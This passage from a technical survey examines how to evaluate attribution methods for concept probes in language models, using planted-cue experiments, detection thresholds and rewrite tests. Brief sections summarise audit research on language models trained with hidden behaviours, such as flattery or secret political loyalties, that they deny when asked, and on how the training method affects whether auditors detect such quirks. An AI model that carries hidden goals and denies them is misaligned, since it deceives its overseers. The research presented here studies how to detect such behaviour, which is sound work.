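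The researchers compared the scores of tokens inside labelled spans with the scores of tokens from texts without the concept. They excluded unlabelled tokens from texts that contain the concept, since attention could have carried information about the concept to those tokens. The two sets of scores overlap heavily, but the highest scores inside the spans clearly exceed almost all the scores from texts without the concept. Most texts with the concept contain at least one token that scores this high.

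This suggests a simple rule for detecting a concept: set a high threshold and report the concept if any token exceeds it. For most concepts from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, the rule worked best with a threshold that only the top 5% to 10% of scores inside labelled spans exceed. A lower threshold catches more genuine cases, but the additional false alarms outweigh the benefit. When the researchers chose the threshold for each concept on separate validation texts, the detection F1 scores (here on a scale from 0 to 1) were:

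| Which score decides | Student essays | Software reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Last token | 0.42 | 0.45 |

A researcher who attributes only the last token's score may therefore be explaining a poor measure of the concept. But the rule has exceptions. On a collection of sarcastic posts, the highest score was best in only one of eight combinations of model and concept vector. For sparse features, the choice of the top fraction made little difference.

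Goldberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention heads that respond to a concept and also write more of it into the activations. In simplified form, such a head changes the concept score sᵢ of token i to

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ · Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, with αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ)

The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each token i, and λ and γ set the strength of the effect. If ten tokens have one score of 2, one of 1 and eight of 0, and λ = γ = 0.5, then after one step the scores are 2.48, 1.29 and 0.15. The gap between the top two scores has grown by 20%, and the gap between the second score and the other eight by 14%. Over many layers, this growth can make a small gap large.

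In the example, every token can attend to every other, which most language models don't allow, but experiments on trained models support the explanation. For 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, switching off the heads that best fit this description reduced the gap between the highest and typical scores more than switching off heads in random order did.

The eight neutral tokens also moved from 0 to 0.15, so the same process that sharpens the highest score also blurs the activation map.

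### A target taken from the text itself

Goldberg and colleagues also use the high-scoring tokens to change what the attribution explains. The usual target is the concept vector v, which they call global because it is the same for every text. Their local target is the mean activation of the high-scoring tokens in the text at hand:

μ(x) = average of hᵢ over all tokens i with v · hᵢ ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold from the detection rule. In the opening request, for example, if only "please" and "explain" exceeded the threshold, μ would be the average of their two activations.

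Whichever target t they use, the number that the attribution divides among the tokens is the average cosine similarity with it:

A(x, t) = (1/n) · [cos(h₁, t) + … + cos(hₙ, t)]

They computed attributions with nine methods and compared the highlighted tokens with the labelled spans. LIME, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and integrated gradients work as described earlier. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the score that remains when it is applied, and SHAP-IQ extends Shapley values to interactions between features. Grad-CAM and CALM come from work on image networks. FullGrad adds the contributions of constants inside the network, and MFABA follows the gradient until the model's decision changes.

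The table gives F1 scores for the Llama model with probe weights as concept vectors. In each cell, the first number is for the global target and the second is for the local one. The last row is an activation map, which compares each token's activation with the target.

| Method | Student essays | Software reviews | Emotional comments | Sarcastic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.32 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.34 | 0.79 → 0.87 |
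| SHAP | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.39 | 0.84 → 0.92 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.39 → 0.39 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.82 → 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.75 → 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.39 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.28 → 0.34 | 0.78 → 0.86 |
| FullGrad | 0.25 → 0.27 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.76 → 0.83 |
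| CALM | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.30 → 0.36 | 0.81 → 0.89 |
| MFABA | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.88 |
| Activation map | 0.35 → 0.21 | 0.44 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.42 | 0.83 → 0.72 |

The local target did at least as well as the global one for every attribution method. Human annotators marked counterclaims and rebuttals in the essays and labelled the topics of sentences in the reviews. On these texts, the local target's average gains were small, at 0.03 for the essays and 0.02 for the reviews. Most of the reported standard errors of the individual scores were larger, ranging from 0.02 to 0.08 for the essays and from 0.08 to 0.11 for the reviews. With a second model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the essay scores stayed between 0.16 and 0.24 for both targets.

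The gains were larger on the other two collections, but these results are weaker evidence because of how the spans were made. The researchers had GPT-4o write neutral sentences around existing comments and tweets, and used the original text as the labelled span. The edges of a span are therefore usually where a person's writing meets GPT-4o's, so attributions could match the spans partly by responding to differences in writing style.

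Span labels also penalise precise attributions. In one comment labelled as gratitude, the labelled span is all 11 words of "I didn't know that, thank you for teaching me something today!" An attribution that highlights only "thank you" has no false highlights, but its F1 score is just 0.31 because it covers two of the 11 words. An attribution that highlights the whole sentence scores 1, although the first seems better at showing which words triggered gratitude.

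This may help to explain the last row of the table. On the emotional comments, the activation map with the global vector matched the human labels best. It scored 0.52, higher than any attribution method with either target, although it isn't designed to identify the triggering words. Attention spreads a concept over neighbouring words, which suits a label that covers a whole sentence.

### Insertion and deletion with two targets

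Goldberg and colleagues report that the local target also gives more faithful attributions, because its insertion and deletion scores are better. With integrated gradients on the essays, for example, the insertion score rose from 0.112 to 0.124, and the deletion score fell from 0.022 to 0.019. (Here, lower is better for deletion.)

However, by the paper's description, these scores track the number that each attribution explains. That number is the average similarity to v for the global target and the average similarity to μ(x) for the local target, so the scores don't measure the same quantity.

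The difference matters because μ contains everything in the high-scoring activations, including the topic. In the two-direction model, where *a* is politeness and *b* is talk about Ruby, suppose that the directions are perpendicular, the probe is perfect (v = a), and the request has one high-scoring token, with activation 2a + b. Then μ is also 2a + b. The token's similarity is 0.89 to the global target and 1 to the local one, so restoring the same words in the same order can produce a higher insertion score with the local target.

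A difference in scale cannot be the whole explanation, because it would also have raised the deletion scores, which fell or stayed the same. But μ is an average of activations from the text itself. Deleting the words that produced these activations removes the pattern that μ describes, so similarity should fall steeply.

The local target can even cause an attribution to highlight an irrelevant word. Suppose the token "Ruby" has the activation 3b, which contains no politeness. Its similarity to the global target is 0, but its similarity to μ is 0.45. A faithful attribution can then give "Ruby" a share of the similarity to μ, although the word contributes nothing to the politeness score.

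Researchers could compare the two attributions fairly by deleting words in the order of each attribution's ranking and recording the same concept score, v · h, both times. In this example, deleting "Ruby" would lower the similarity to μ but leave the politeness score unchanged.

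## Experiments that plant a misleading cue

Human annotations record which words people respond to, so they can't show which words a model relied on. Researchers can get much better evidence by planting a cue. They add a known token to the training texts so that it determines the label, train a model on those texts, and check that the model uses the token. A faithful attribution should then rank that token first.

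The check is necessary because planting a cue in the data doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that the features that determine the label may not be the ones that influence the model. If the model never learned the cue, an attribution that assigns it no importance is correct.

### A protocol for text classifiers

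Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, worked this idea out for three collections of English texts. SST2 contains short extracts from film reviews, about 20 tokens long on average. IMDB contains film reviews about ten times as long. The third collection consists of comments by Wikipedia editors, 9% of which are toxic. Into each collection they planted three kinds of cue, made of tokens that didn't occur in the original texts:

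| Cue | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" or "#1" determines the label, but only if a particular third token is in the text too |
| Ordered pair | "#0" before "#1" means label 0, and the reverse order means label 1 |

The two-token cues imitate a shortcut that BERT classifiers learn from real IMDB reviews. When a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", the classifiers largely ignore the rest of the text, although "3" by itself carries no information about the film.

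To plant an ordered pair, Bastings and colleagues picked a real text and a token order at random, inserted the two tokens at random positions in that order, and replaced the label with the one the rule prescribes. These altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that the presence of a strange token wasn't enough to determine the label.

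They then trained one model on the original data and a second model of the same design on the mixed data. They did this with BERT and with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time. Two tests on new texts, all of which contained the cue, verified what the models had learned:

- The model trained with the cue should get close to 100% of the labels right. The lowest accuracy was 99.7%.
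- The model that never saw the cue should do no better than chance. Its accuracy was 50% every time.

The near-perfect accuracy shows that the model learned the rule and applies it to new texts. The 50% accuracy shows that nothing else in these texts predicts the label. On ordinary texts without a cue, the models trained with cues lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, so they had also learned the original task.

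In these tests, the cue should rank first, but other words may have nonzero shares. For example, "awful" may still lower a review's score a little even when the cue determines its label.

Bastings and colleagues used two measures. If k is the number of cue tokens in a text,

precision at k = average over texts of (cue tokens among the k highest-ranked tokens) / k

mean rank = average over texts of the position of the lowest-ranked cue token

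Suppose an attribution ranks "#0" first and "#1" ninth. For this text, its precision at 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 9 (the best possible is 2). If it had ranked "#1" ninetieth, its precision would still be 0.5, but its rank would be 90.

### Which methods found the cue

The table gives the precision on the short film reviews. The mask row uses the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text, with the unknown-word token replacing the removed words.

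| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
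| Integrated gradients, mask | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The length of the gradient was the best method for BERT, with a precision of at least 0.87 on all nine combinations of dataset and cue. Some researchers had dismissed it as too simple because it has no sign. On the LSTM, it usually found only one token of a two-token cue. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged.

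Small choices in how attributions were computed had a large effect on precision. Taking the mean of the gradient's entries instead of its length cut precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel. For integrated gradients with the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the raw output lowered precision for single tokens in the Wikipedia comments from 0.69 to 0.28. The other gradient methods hardly changed, but this drop is a reason to attribute a probe's dot product rather than the probability computed from it.

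Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, a common setting for text, failed on BERT. Its precision matched that of gradient times input in all nine combinations, whether it took 100 steps or 1,000. BERT's design may explain this. Before its first layer, BERT rescales each embedding to a standard size, so multiplying all the embeddings by the same positive number α should leave the output unchanged:

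S(αx) = S(x)

The gradient at αx is then 1/α times the gradient at x. Every point on the path from zero gives the same shares up to a common factor, so averaging over the path can't change their order. The score changes only right next to the baseline, where the steps miss it.

Using more steps than Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's five would therefore not always help integrated gradients. LIME did improve with more computation, but the gains leveled off. For ordered pairs in long reviews, its precision on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 altered copies to 0.70 with 1,000, and only to 0.71 with 3,000.

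Each of these figures comes from one trained model and one run, so small differences between methods mean little. The large differences do show that a method can't be called faithful in general. On the same reviews, gradient times input found all the single-token cues in the LSTM but fewer than a third of them in BERT.

### Planted messages in language models

BERT is small by current standards, and its texts here were short. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested attribution on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. They planted the cue in the prompt, so there was no need to train a model on it. One prompt hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long essay on other subjects and asked for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they attributed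 the answer to the prompt's tokens and computed

hit ratio = share of the instructions, the secret message and the question / total share

The essay has nothing to do with the answer, so the ratio should ideally be 100%. With Llama-2-7B it was far lower:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient, length | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% |
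| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% |
| Attention bias optimisation | 41.8% | 18.8% |

AT2 learns to predict a token's influence from the model's attention weights. Attention bias optimisation, Zhang and colleagues' own method, adds an adjustable number to the attention each token receives. It searches for the numbers that make the answer most probable, while penalising large ones, and uses the resulting numbers as the shares.

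An attribution could rank "Yin" first and still have a low hit ratio, because the small shares of irrelevant tokens add up over a long essay. About 75 of the 1,000 tokens were relevant, so a hit ratio of 21.2% means that a relevant token received on average 3.3 times the share of an irrelevant one. The measure may also favour Zhang and colleagues' method, since its penalty on large numbers keeps the shares of irrelevant tokens small.

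Another of their tests depends only on the ranking. They deleted 95% of the tokens in long question-answering prompts, lowest share first. Qwen3-14B then answered 51% of the questions correctly with their method's ranking, 36% with AT2's and 10% with the gradient's length. The gradient's length, which worked so well on BERT, therefore seems a poor choice for long prompts in large models. A two-sentence request is a much easier case, but it also has sentence breaks and function words such as "the" and "of", where the misplaced shares largely fell.

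Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, planted signals to test attribution to sparse features instead of words. They used GPT-2 Small and pairs of minimally different texts, so they knew where the sentiment had changed. They measured the probability that an attribution ranks a relevant item above an irrelevant one, where chance is 0.5. This probability was 0.792 when they had inserted a sentiment signal and 0.520 when they had deleted one. Word attribution is similarly limited because it can't highlight a missing word, such as the "please" whose absence makes a request sound curt.

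### Cues the tester doesn't know

All these experiments test whether a method finds a cue that the tester is already looking for. Someone inspecting a politeness probe usually doesn't know which cues to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always appeared with the same class.

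To verify that a model used the cue, they took images that the model did not assign to that class, added the cue, and computed

spurious score = fraction of these images that the model now assigns to the cue's class

A score above 0.85 meant the model relied on the cue. A model counted as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every cue.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag, first for the hand X-rays and then for the dogs. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

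| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-reliant model on images with the tag, against the tag's true location | 0.65, 0.71 | 0.67, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.88 |
| Cue-reliant and clean models on images without the tag | 0.37, 0.42 | 0.35, 0.39 | 0.75, 0.64 |
| Clean model on images with the tag, against the tag's true location | 0.56, 0.76 | 0.46, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.81 |

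The top row shows that the methods could locate a visible cue when the tester supplied images containing it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

The bottom row, which measures false alarms, is the most worrying. The clean model did not use the tag, but its maps still highlighted it. On the dog photographs, the clean model's gradient maps matched the tag's location slightly better (0.76) than those of the model that relied on the tag (0.71).

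Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and training-point ranking. TCAV measures how much a model's output for a class responds to a concept vector, such as one for stripes. When the researchers included the cue in the list of concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms. When the cue wasn't on the list, the results for the other concepts did not distinguish a cue-reliant model from a clean one. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction. With a cue-reliant model, more of the top examples contained the cue, but a person would have to know what to look for to notice this.

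In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. One group knew about possible spurious cues and the other did not. The median ratings for the cue-reliant classifier were:

| Explanation shown | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 3 | 3 |
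| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who knew about the cues and saw TCAV results rejected the classifier.

### The reply: is the information there at all?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that similarity between maps is hard to interpret. They made up an ideal explanation method, whose maps highlight exactly what they should, and a useless one, whose maps are pure noise. On Adebayo and colleagues' measure of similarity for known cues, the ideal method scored 1.000 and the useless one scored 0.965. On the other two measures, their scores differed by less than 0.01.

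Their alternative replaces the user with a classifier, which takes one explanation at a time and predicts whether the model behind it relies on a cue. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from models not used in its training. A score of 0.5 means the classifier got no useful information from the explanations. The scale is the same for heatmaps, lists of training examples and concepts, so their scores can be compared.

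For each cue, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used 70 of each to train the classifier and 30 of each to test it. The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the cue was a small square, a stripe or random noise. For heatmaps made with integrated gradients, the scores were:

| Cue | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, no cue and another class | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, no cue and another class |
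|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Lists of influential training examples scored between 0.68 and 0.89, and concept extraction scored between 0.57 and 0.74.

The surprising results are in the columns for images with no cue. These images came from classes unrelated to the cue, and people see nothing odd in their heatmaps. But the classifier could tell almost without error, from a single heatmap of a 3D shape, whether the model relied on a cue in other classes.

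This result is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' study. Cardozo and colleagues showed that the maps contain information about the cue, and they agree that people often can't see it. Their classifier also learned from 140 models whose reliance on the cue was known, an advantage that no user has. No such models exist for a cue that nobody has thought of. The classifier's score is therefore an upper estimate of what a tester could learn from the explanations, and Adebayo and colleagues' study is better evidence of what people do learn from them.

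### What carries over from images to text

Unknown cues in text should be easier to spot when they are words, because a reader who sees "Ruby" highlighted in request after request can name the cue at once. But if none of the inspected requests mentions Ruby, the maps may look sensible, as with the X-rays without a tag. Testers are much less likely to miss the cue in this way if they compute attributions for thousands of requests and average each word's share.

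Some text cues are spread across a whole request. A probe might treat a request as polite because it is long or has a certain word order, and no single token represents either property. Bastings and colleagues restricted their protocol to cues made of tokens because a reader could hardly infer a grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

False alarms occur in text too. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas in random order, with random labels. The models had nothing to learn and performed at chance level, so the highlights should have been spread evenly over positions and tokens. Instead, every combination of model, dataset and attribution method produced a pattern that chance could not explain. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards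 the start of the text, while integrated gradients highlighted full stops more than commas.

These highlights would mislead anyone who took them as evidence of a cue in the data. They may still be partly faithful to the model, because a model trained on random labels has to base its guesses on something. Kamp and colleagues attribute the patterns to the method, the model and the random seed together. A false alarm about the model is harder to prove, and requires showing that changing the highlighted word does not change the score.

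Attribution may not be the best place to start when looking for hidden behaviour in large language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, that the models deny when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that use other models to write many varied prompts. The variety makes it more likely that one prompt contains the trigger.

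### Planting a cue in a politeness probe

When the cue is planted in a concept probe's training data, only the probe learns it and the language model stays unchanged. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, trains a probe to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. This biased probe picks up both gender and profession, and it is compared with a probe trained directly on the intended concept.

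How much a probe relies on the planted cue is hard to predict. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a biased probe on the small model Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, which was the cue. On Gemma-2-2B with a large batch size, the probe's accuracy for gender was below 55%, so it had hardly learned the cue. A high learning rate made the results vary from run to run. A probe that ignores the cue can't show whether an attribution method would detect it, so experimenters need to check that the probe has learned the cue, as with BERT.

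The protocol could be adapted to politeness as follows.

1. Take the most and least polite quarters of the Stanford requests, and put a topic label in front of each, either "Ruby:" or "Python:". Invented tokens such as "#0" would be unsuitable, because the language model never learned an embedding for them.
2. Make two training sets from the same requests. In the biased set, every polite request gets "Ruby:" and every impolite one gets "Python:". In the balanced set, a coin toss decides.
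3. Train a probe on each set, with the same layer and settings. The probe trained on the balanced set is the twin.
4. Verify both probes on the less clear-cut requests from the two middle quarters, with labels assigned at random. The biased probe should call most of those with "Ruby:" polite and most of those with "Python:" impolite. The twin should agree with this rule only about half of the time.
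5. Compute attributions for the same new requests with both probes, and count how often "Ruby" ranks first.

The biased probe's count is the detection rate (precision at 1), and the twin's count is the false-alarm rate if the twin ignores the label. This can be checked for each request by swapping "Ruby:" for "Python:" and recomputing the twin's score. If the score changes noticeably, the language model itself may link Ruby with politeness, and the highlight is not a false alarm.

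Suppose two attribution methods produced these invented results:

| Method | "Ruby" first, biased probe | "Ruby" first, twin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 5% |

If half of all probes were biased in this way, 95 out of 155 highlights on "Ruby" from method A (61%) would come from a biased probe, compared with 80 out of 85 (94%) from method B. Testing only the biased probe would miss this difference and make method A look better. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports the same two kinds of error for language models that list which supplied information they relied on. Its omission rate measures influences the model leaves out, and its false-attribution rate measures those it wrongly includes.

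The same design can test remedies. Linear probes tend to rely on simple features, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) recommends transforming the activations before training so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A third probe, trained on whitened activations from the biased set, would show whether whitening reduces the effect of swapping the labels. Another test could reverse the cue, as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does with data in which truth goes against the suspected confounders.

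### Cues that are too easy

A cue that always determines the label is much stronger than most real ones. On Stack Exchange, for example, a mention of Ruby only shifts the odds that a request is polite. A method that finds the planted cue "#0" every time might miss "Ruby" when that word contributes only a little alongside "thanks" and "could you".

The biased set should be built at several correlation strengths. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 sentences, controlling how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and scientific subjects, occurred together. Probes trained on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B tracked the intended concepts equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and less well above that. With two equally common topic labels, a correlation of 0.5 means the label matches the politeness class in 75% of requests.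 A probe may barely use the cue at that strength, so there would be little for attribution to detect.

Probes on natural data can still be unreliable. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that concept vectors from classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious cues.

The way researchers plant a behavior in a model also affects how easily others can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Four techniques for reading the models' internals still succeeded far more often with some training methods than with others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original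 training data instead of adding them afterwards, and much harder when one model had learned them from another's outputs. The four techniques did not include input attribution, but its results may also depend on how a cue was planted, so tests that plant cues in only one way deserve caution. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that the training method strongly affected how often an audit succeeded.

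Ordinary words make more realistic cues than "#0". *GECOBench* (2024) uses sentences in male, female and non-binary versions, so the words that determine the label are known, and *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) plants the names of actors in film reviews. However, ordinary words make the right answer less certain, because a pretrained model already associates "she" or a famous actor with many other things and may respond to the word because of those associations rather than the planted one.

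## Tests with rewritten text and new datasets

Planted cues let researchers test an attribution method against a known answer. When a probe is trained on ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which cues affect the concept score, but attribution can suggest a possible cue, such as the word "hi". Researchers can then change that cue, leave the rest of the text alone and recompute the score. They can also try the probe on texts from a new source, where the cue may no longer accompany the concept.

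### Four versions of each request

Suppose "hi" gets a large share of the politeness score in many requests. To test it, write each request in four versions: polite or rude, with "hi" or without it. "Hi, could you please explain how the loop ends?" might become "Hi, just tell me how the loop ends already." Then average the scores of each version over many requests. Here are some invented results:

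| | With "hi" | Without "hi" | Effect of "hi" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Rude | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Effect of politeness | 1.1 | 1.3 | |

The two main effects are averages over the rows and columns:

politeness effect = (1.1 + 1.3) / 2 = 1.2

cue effect = (1.2 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.3

A rude request with "hi" scores higher on average (1.0) than a polite one without it (0.9), so the probe responds slightly more to the greeting than to everything else that makes the request polite.

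Comparing polite and rude texts as they occur in a dataset would hide this problem. If 90% of the polite requests and 10% of the rude ones contain "hi", the mean scores are 1.98 for polite requests and −0.26 for rude ones. The gap of 2.24 makes the probe look excellent, but nearly half of it comes from the greeting. If instead 10% of the polite requests and 90% of the rude ones contain "hi", the means are 1.02 and 0.86, and the probe barely separates the two classes.

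Adding "hi" may also make a request more polite, since greetings are a known politeness strategy, so part of the cue effect of 1.3 could be correct. Human ratings of all four versions can show how much. If the ratings showed a politeness effect of 1.3 and a greeting effect of 0.2, the greeting would have 15% as much influence as the rest of the request on the raters, compared with 108% on the probe. The probe would therefore overweight the greeting about sevenfold. The same comparison works for words with negative shares, such as "script" in the example of a suppressor variable.

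### Rewriters that change too much

Writing thousands of versions by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to do it. In *RATE*, a paper on explaining reward models, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied the errors this introduces. Reward models score a chatbot's answers and help to train it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, it often corrected typos too.

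Suppose typos lower the politeness score by 0.5, and a polite request has both "hi" and typos. It scores 1.6. A rewrite without "hi" also loses its typos and scores 0.9, so the greeting seems to be worth 0.7 instead of 1.2. Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice:

single rewrite: S(original with "hi") − S(rewrite without "hi")

double rewrite: S(rewrite with "hi" put back) − S(rewrite without "hi")

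Putting "hi" back into the clean text gives 2.1, and 2.1 − 0.9 is the correct 1.2. Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so the effect of its typo fixes cancels out.

To check the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Typos should affect a reward model's score, but the first letter should not. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening from "It" to "Great" and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored "It", and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate would attribute a 2-point loss to the vowel, but the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is correctly zero. As the researchers added more typos across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimates stayed close to it.

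For several leading reward models, a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested a much stronger preference for length than double rewriting did. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score without interacting with the attribute. Greetings could violate the first assumption. If the rewriter writes "Hi there!" when adding a greeting but leaves other exclamation marks alone when removing a greeting, the measured effect of "hi" includes the effect of "there!".

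A language model can also look for a trigger word when nobody suspects a particular one. To test sparse features, Ma and colleagues had a model state an explicit hypothesis about what a feature detects, then write texts to test it. For a politeness score, these texts could include paraphrases that keep a request polite but avoid words like "please".

### When a relevant word counts for too much

A word can belong to a concept and still have too much influence on the concept's score. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, tested three abusive-language classifiers for this fault. Words for negative emotions, such as "disgusting", are common in abuse, but people also use them to object to it. A classifier that labels every text containing such a word as abusive treats the word as sufficient for abuse.

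Their test texts all contained the cue. Half of the 280 texts were hateful descriptions of a group as "disgusting" or similar, and the other half condemned such language, as in "You have to stop calling [them] disgusting." The researchers moved the classifier's decision threshold through every value from 0 to 1 and computed

false sufficiency = 1 − average accuracy over all thresholds

A classifier that gives both kinds of text the same probabilities is right half the time at every threshold, so it scores 0.5. The classifier trained on the Jigsaw dataset scored 0.40, the one trained on Civil Comments scored 0.41, and the one trained on TweetEval scored 0.50. By this measure, the TweetEval classifier did no better than if it had ignored the context.

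However, the measure also penalises a classifier whose probabilities are all high. Suppose a classifier gives every hateful text a probability of 0.95 and every objection 0.90. Any threshold between these values separates the two groups perfectly, but the classifier's false sufficiency is still 0.475. Ranking the texts by probability would show that the classifier uses the context.

Nejadgholi and colleagues also tried a test that needs no labelled texts. They made a concept vector from template sentences with 368 emotion words and measured how strongly each classifier's output rose along that vector, as TCAV does. The average size of the positive effects was 0.15 for TweetEval, 0.05 for Civil Comments and 0.04 for Jigsaw. The same classifier did worst on both tests, though with only three classifiers this could be chance.

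The corresponding test for politeness would use polite and impolite requests that all contain "please", including orders that begin with it. If a probe gives both groups similar scores, it is detecting the word rather than how people use it.

### Cues made of many words

A cue can also be a topic that writers mention in many different ways. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, give the example of food in reviews. If most training reviews that mention food are favourable, a classifier may be more likely to label a review favourable when it mentions "Thai steak", even if those words never occurred in training.

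Their measure compares accuracy on texts with and without the subject, separately for each label:

Δ₁ = accuracy on favourable reviews that mention food − accuracy on favourable reviews that don't

Δ₀ = the same difference for unfavourable reviews

bias = Δ₁ − Δ₀

If mentions of food push a classifier towards predicting praise, it will be more accurate on favourable reviews that mention food and less accurate on unfavourable ones, which counts as a positive bias. Overall accuracy can hide this bias because the gains offset the losses. On film reviews that mention music, the small model DistilBERT had a bias of 12.1 percentage points, but on sets balanced by label its accuracy was 88.9% with music and 91.6% without, a difference of only 2.7 points.

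Zhou and colleagues tried several remedies on eight subjects for which the classifier had shown a bias. Masking the ten words most associated with each subject reduced the average size of the bias only from 4.9 to 4.4 points. The classifier could presumably still recognise the subject from other words. Adding reviews in which ChatGPT had inserted the subject without changing the verdict reduced the average bias to 2.7 points.

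The same could happen in a politeness probe that has learned to favour talk about Ruby. Deleting "Ruby" from the training texts would leave "Rails" and "gem", and an attribution might divide the topic's influence among these words in shares too small to notice. Replacing "Ruby" with "Python" once would also miss most of the influence, so the test requires rewriting everything that reveals the topic.

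### Probes for harmful requests

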